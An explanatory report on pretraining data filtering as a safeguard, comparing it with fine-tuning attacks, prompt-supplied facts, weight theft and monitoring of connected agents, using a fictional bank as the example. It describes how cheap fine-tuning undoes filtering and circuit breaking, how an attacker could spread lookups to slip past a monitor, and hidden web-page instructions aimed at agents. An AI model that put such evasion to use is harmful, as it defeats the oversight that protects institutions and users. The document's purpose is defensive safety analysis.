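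The filter had two stages. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and software searched the training corpus for those terms. About 92 percent of the documents in the corpus contained too few of the terms to need further review. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. The run took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

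The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught. That was 8.4 percent of the main corpus and 9.4 percent of a smaller collection used at the end of training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. When the models had to judge each answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the proxy questions. Ordinary multiple-choice questions are a less reliable test, because the options give clues. On the original benchmark, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent.

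The researchers saw no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading, and 53 school and professional subjects outside biology. They warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect. The researchers did not train their models to act as assistants, and the models were weaker than other open models of the same size.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

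One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject. It quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. The same fine-tuning taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. Likewise, a model that had never learned the address of Corbel's data centre would not learn it from fine-tuning on articles about other banks.

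Placing the information in the prompt was far more effective. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking did not, but every safeguard failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

The researchers designed these questions to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. The test is therefore a good guide to what would happen if a user gave a filtered model a document containing Corbel's address, but a poorer guide to whether a model could do biological research after reading a few papers.

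Circuit breaking would probably not help an entity filter much, because a model that could not use addresses would be useless to Corbel's customers.

### How easily fine-tuning restores the knowledge

Researchers have since tested filtering on other models, with mixed results. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each of their medical models until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as one that had unlearned medicine after training.

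The absolute amount of data needed can still be tiny. *DETER* reports that a model with about a billion parameters, trained without medical documents, matched its unfiltered counterpart after further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. Adding a penalty for medical ability during pretraining raised the amount needed to about 2 million tokens.

The 100,000-token figure is hard to compare with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The smaller figure is based on how well a model predicts medical text, which may partly reflect vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer factual questions. The unfiltered model behind the smaller figure had also trained on much less text, so its performance was easier to match.

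In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but largely kept their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability and cost at most about $80 in computing time for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

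Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting this data could be the larger obstacle, because the documents and test questions they used cost their creators more than $200,000.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the original result more directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They report that in short fine-tuning tests on the same models, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse.

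This dispute matters a great deal for dangerous biology but much less for entity filtering, because someone can tell a model where a data centre is without fine-tuning it.

### Short facts and long skills

The biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning contain about 150 million tokens, so a prompt of a million tokens could hold less than 1 percent of them. An address such as "18 Tannery Road, Pellworth" is about ten tokens long, so the addresses of 100,000 data centres would fit in the same prompt.

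A model also needs background knowledge to use the details it is given. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could repeat medical terms from a question but almost always misused them, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A model trained with an entity filter should not have this problem with Tannery Road, because it would still know what banks, data centres and addresses are.

Particulars are often easy to find. Company registers list directors and registered addresses, public bodies publish staff directories, and maps show where many facilities are. By contrast, someone compiling a course in a difficult science has to find many documents, judge which are reliable and put them in a sensible order.

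For a few facts, a prompt may work better than training, since Hu and colleagues' model could combine new facts only when they were in its prompt. A searchable copy would be a simpler and more accurate way to add a whole company register than fine-tuning, though fine-tuning might also work.

The contrast between facts and skills has limits, though. Retrieval can supply expertise a passage at a time, which may be enough for a single question. An attack on an institution may also require dozens of particulars, some of them obscure. Someone who found Corbel's published address would still not know the building's internal layout, the kind of information RAND found hardest to get.

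A user or model must also know what to look for. With general knowledge of banking, either could guess that Corbel has a payment software supplier and try to find its name, but would not know to look for a weakness that no other bank has. A model trained on unfiltered text might mention that weakness unprompted, so filtering could make a real difference there.

### Details that are not public

Internal procedures and passwords don't appear in registers or staff directories. The value of filtering them depends on whether they have ever leaked.

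If Corbel's procedure for approving large transfers has never left the bank, no training corpus contains it and a filter has nothing to remove. An employee, or someone who later steals a copy, could still put the procedure in a prompt. If it has leaked and is still online, a search may find it as easily as the bank's address.

Filtering is most useful when a leaked document has disappeared from the web. Suppose a website publishes Corbel's procedure for a week, and a developer's software copies the page for a training corpus before the site deletes it. A search would find nothing, but a model trained on the page might retain some of the procedure and could be the only practical source for most users.

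Passwords and other credentials differ somewhat because the bank can change them as soon as it discovers a leak. Developers usually take months to turn newly collected text into a finished model, so many leaked passwords will have stopped working by then. Removing them is still sensible because some leaks go unnoticed and detectors find passwords more easily than most other details.

Procedures are harder to filter because they can run to many pages and often contain no names or numbers that a detector would recognise. A model can also guess part of a procedure, because banks face similar risks and regulators publish rules for them. It might infer that large transfers need a second person's approval, but it could not infer the amount at which Corbel's rule applies.

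An AI agent can also sign in with a password that its model doesn't receive. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Dots, agents inside ChatGPT, can sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords once the user approves. OpenAI says that when the password comes from the password manager 1Password, the model doesn't receive it. The agent then stays signed in until the session expires. Removing every password from the training data would not affect this, because the agent's access to an account comes from the user's permission.

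### A sealed model and a connected agent

Filtering most affects a sealed model, which runs without an internet connection. A user who wants the model's help with a plan involving Corbel must first find each missing detail and type it in. Finding the address of the head office might take a few minutes, while finding the location of a control room might take weeks. The user might also give up, or make a mistake that the model cannot correct.

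OpenAI's Dots agents are close to the opposite extreme. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers to more expensive plans and extended them to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December. Each agent has its own computer in the cloud and can reach more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026).

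OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples of tasks for an agent, such as watching several websites for suitable apartments, or noticing that a television has dropped in price and checking whether the shop will refund the difference. Looking up a bank's published address is easier than either. Filtering would usually delay such an agent by seconds.

| | Sealed model | Connected agent |
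|---|---|---|
| Published details | The user must find them and type them in | The agent can find them itself |
| Leaked details that have left the web | Missing unless the user has a copy | Missing unless the user or a connected account has a copy |
| Delay caused by filtering | Minutes to weeks of human work | Usually seconds |
| Evidence of the lookup | Perhaps the user's own search history | The agent's activity log, if the operator keeps one |

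O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little when it merely searches for something a person could have found with the same tool. This applies to looking up one address, but less to a long investigation, where an agent can read and compare hundreds of pages while its user does something else.

Filtering mainly forces a connected agent to look up missing details visibly. An agent that had memorised the address of Corbel's data centre could use it without any outward sign until it acted. A filtered agent would have to search for the address first, so a monitor could notice earlier.

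Filtering could also make an agent easier to deceive. If a fraudulent website gave a false account number for Corbel, an agent that remembered the bank's real web address might notice that something was wrong. An agent trained on filtered data would have less to compare the website with. Web pages can also contain hidden instructions meant for agents, and Xcelcor reports OpenAI's warning that its own protections reduce but do not remove this risk.

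### If someone copies the weights

A model is cut off from outside information only while it stays on an isolated computer. Someone who steals its weights, or downloads them after the developer releases them, can run it elsewhere and connect it to a search engine. That copy still lacks the details filtered out of its training data, but the developer's monitoring and access rules don't apply to it.

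Those gaps are a minor inconvenience to the thief if the missing details are published. They matter more for details that a search can't find, such as Corbel's transfer procedure, now that the page describing it has been deleted.

They also let a developer keep sensitive details outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on filtered text and give it access to a restricted database only when it works for trusted users. Ostmere's central bank could then use the model with full records of Corbel's accounts, while the public used the same model without them. Someone who stole the weights would not get those records unless they also broke into the database.

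Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, which confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training so that the developer can delete that part before release. The developer can then keep a version with the knowledge for trusted users and release one without it to everyone else. However, anyone who stole the trusted version would also get the knowledge, so a separate database seems safer for particulars.

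### Logging and restricting lookups

A supporter of entity filtering could argue that easy lookups are acceptable if the developer can record them and block the dangerous ones. Dots already have some of the necessary controls. Riley reports that users can open an agent's computer at any time to see what it is doing. Actions that could affect a user's accounts or share information must first pass an automatic review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. An agent looking for ways to help without an assigned task can read from connected apps but cannot change anything in them.

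OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users choose which apps to connect and can set their own rules. For long-running agents inside the company, OpenAI combines automatic review, a separate identity for each agent, and tools for observing what the agents do. The separate identities let an investigator tell from the logs which agent did what.

These controls seem aimed mainly at actions. Reading a public web page about Corbel doesn't change an account or send anyone a message, so it might not prompt a review. A developer who wanted to benefit from lookups being visible would need a monitor that examined them.

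Most of the searches such a monitor checked would be innocent. Suppose agents look up details about banks ten million times a day, and 100 of those lookups are preparation for an attack. A monitor that caught 90 percent of the dangerous lookups and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the others would raise about 10,090 alarms a day, of which only 90, fewer than one in a hundred, would be real.

Looking at a series of searches would help detect an attacker. Many people need a bank's address, but few need to look up its data centre, software supplier and central bank account in the same afternoon. A patient attacker could still spread the searches over several weeks or accounts, or use an ordinary search engine for some of them.

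Filtering would itself increase the number of innocent searches. Cohen and colleagues' masked model searched over a third more often than its ordinary counterpart.

Unlike filtering, blocking lookups lets a developer change the rules in a day without retraining the model. But a rule against looking up Corbel would also stop its customers from finding a branch. A more practical rule would block narrow categories, such as account numbers and the locations of control rooms, for everyone except trusted users.

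A separate monitor trained on unfiltered text may be better than the filtered model at deciding which requests to refuse. After training to refuse medical questions, Rathi and Radford's model with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, but their filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. A model trained with an entity filter might learn to refuse all requests for account numbers without being able to tell a major bank from one invented for a novel. The monitor could make that distinction.

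All these controls depend on the developer or another responsible company running the agent. Someone with a copy of the weights can turn off the logs. If they have also downloaded a company register, they can search it on their own computer, where nobody else will see the lookup.
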